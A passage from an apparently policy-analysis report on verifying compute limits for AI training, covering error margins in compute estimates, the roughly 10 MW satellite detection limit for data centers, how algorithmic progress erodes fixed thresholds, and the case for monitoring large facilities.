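| Power, peak speed, share and duration | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |

The same margin applies in the other direction, so without further evidence an observer needs an estimate of at least 5.9 × 10²⁵ to be 95% confident of a violation. An estimate between 1.7 × 10²⁴ and 5.9 × 10²⁵, a 35-fold range, can justify asking questions but not concluding whether there was a violation.

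A compute limit meant to control capability needs another margin, even if everyone measures compute perfectly, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. Suppose a government wants to prevent models as capable as those a typical leading developer makes with 10²⁶ FLOP. To cover 95% of leading developers, it would have to set the limit about eight times lower, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

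### Small sites and falling compute requirements

Satellites also can't detect data centers below a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten put this limit at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, based on one test of a program that identifies data centers. The program found every site in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW.

The likely reason is cooling. A 10 MW site can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where large cooling towers look out of place. A 1 MW site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a shipping container.

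Sites below the satellite limit can still do a lot of training. At 23% utilization, 10 MW of GB200 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap in the treaty drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in about two days. Even 55 of these chips, which need little more than 0.1 MW, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers larger than 0.1 MW worldwide, most of which probably hold no AI chips.

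Algorithmic progress makes small sites matter more. The central estimate for the hypothetical run equals about 50 MW of computers working for three months. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the same capability would need 5 MW after one year and 0.5 MW after two. The power needed would fall below the satellite limit in about eight months, or in a little over two years if efficiency only doubles annually. The decline would be slower if some gains appear only in large runs.

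A fixed threshold therefore becomes a less accurate indicator of capability over time, and how it should change depends on its purpose. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP as frontier training runs grow. A limit meant to keep a particular capability out of reach would have to be lowered instead. Baker and colleagues doubt that any such limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before similar abilities spread.

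### The case for monitoring facilities

Despite these errors, monitoring facilities is useful because the largest sites are easy to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. That is few enough for a government to examine each one and decide where to send inspectors.

A ceiling on compute also holds whatever recipe the developer chose, because it rests on the site's power, chip type and opening date.

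The same evidence can expose large errors in a registry. If the owner of the hypothetical site registered only 20,000 GB200 chips, the power estimate would imply room for almost six times as many. The combined uncertainty about power and chips is only a factor of 1.8, so inspectors would have good reason to visit. They could do so before there was a trained model to test, because cooling equipment is often visible months before the chips start running.
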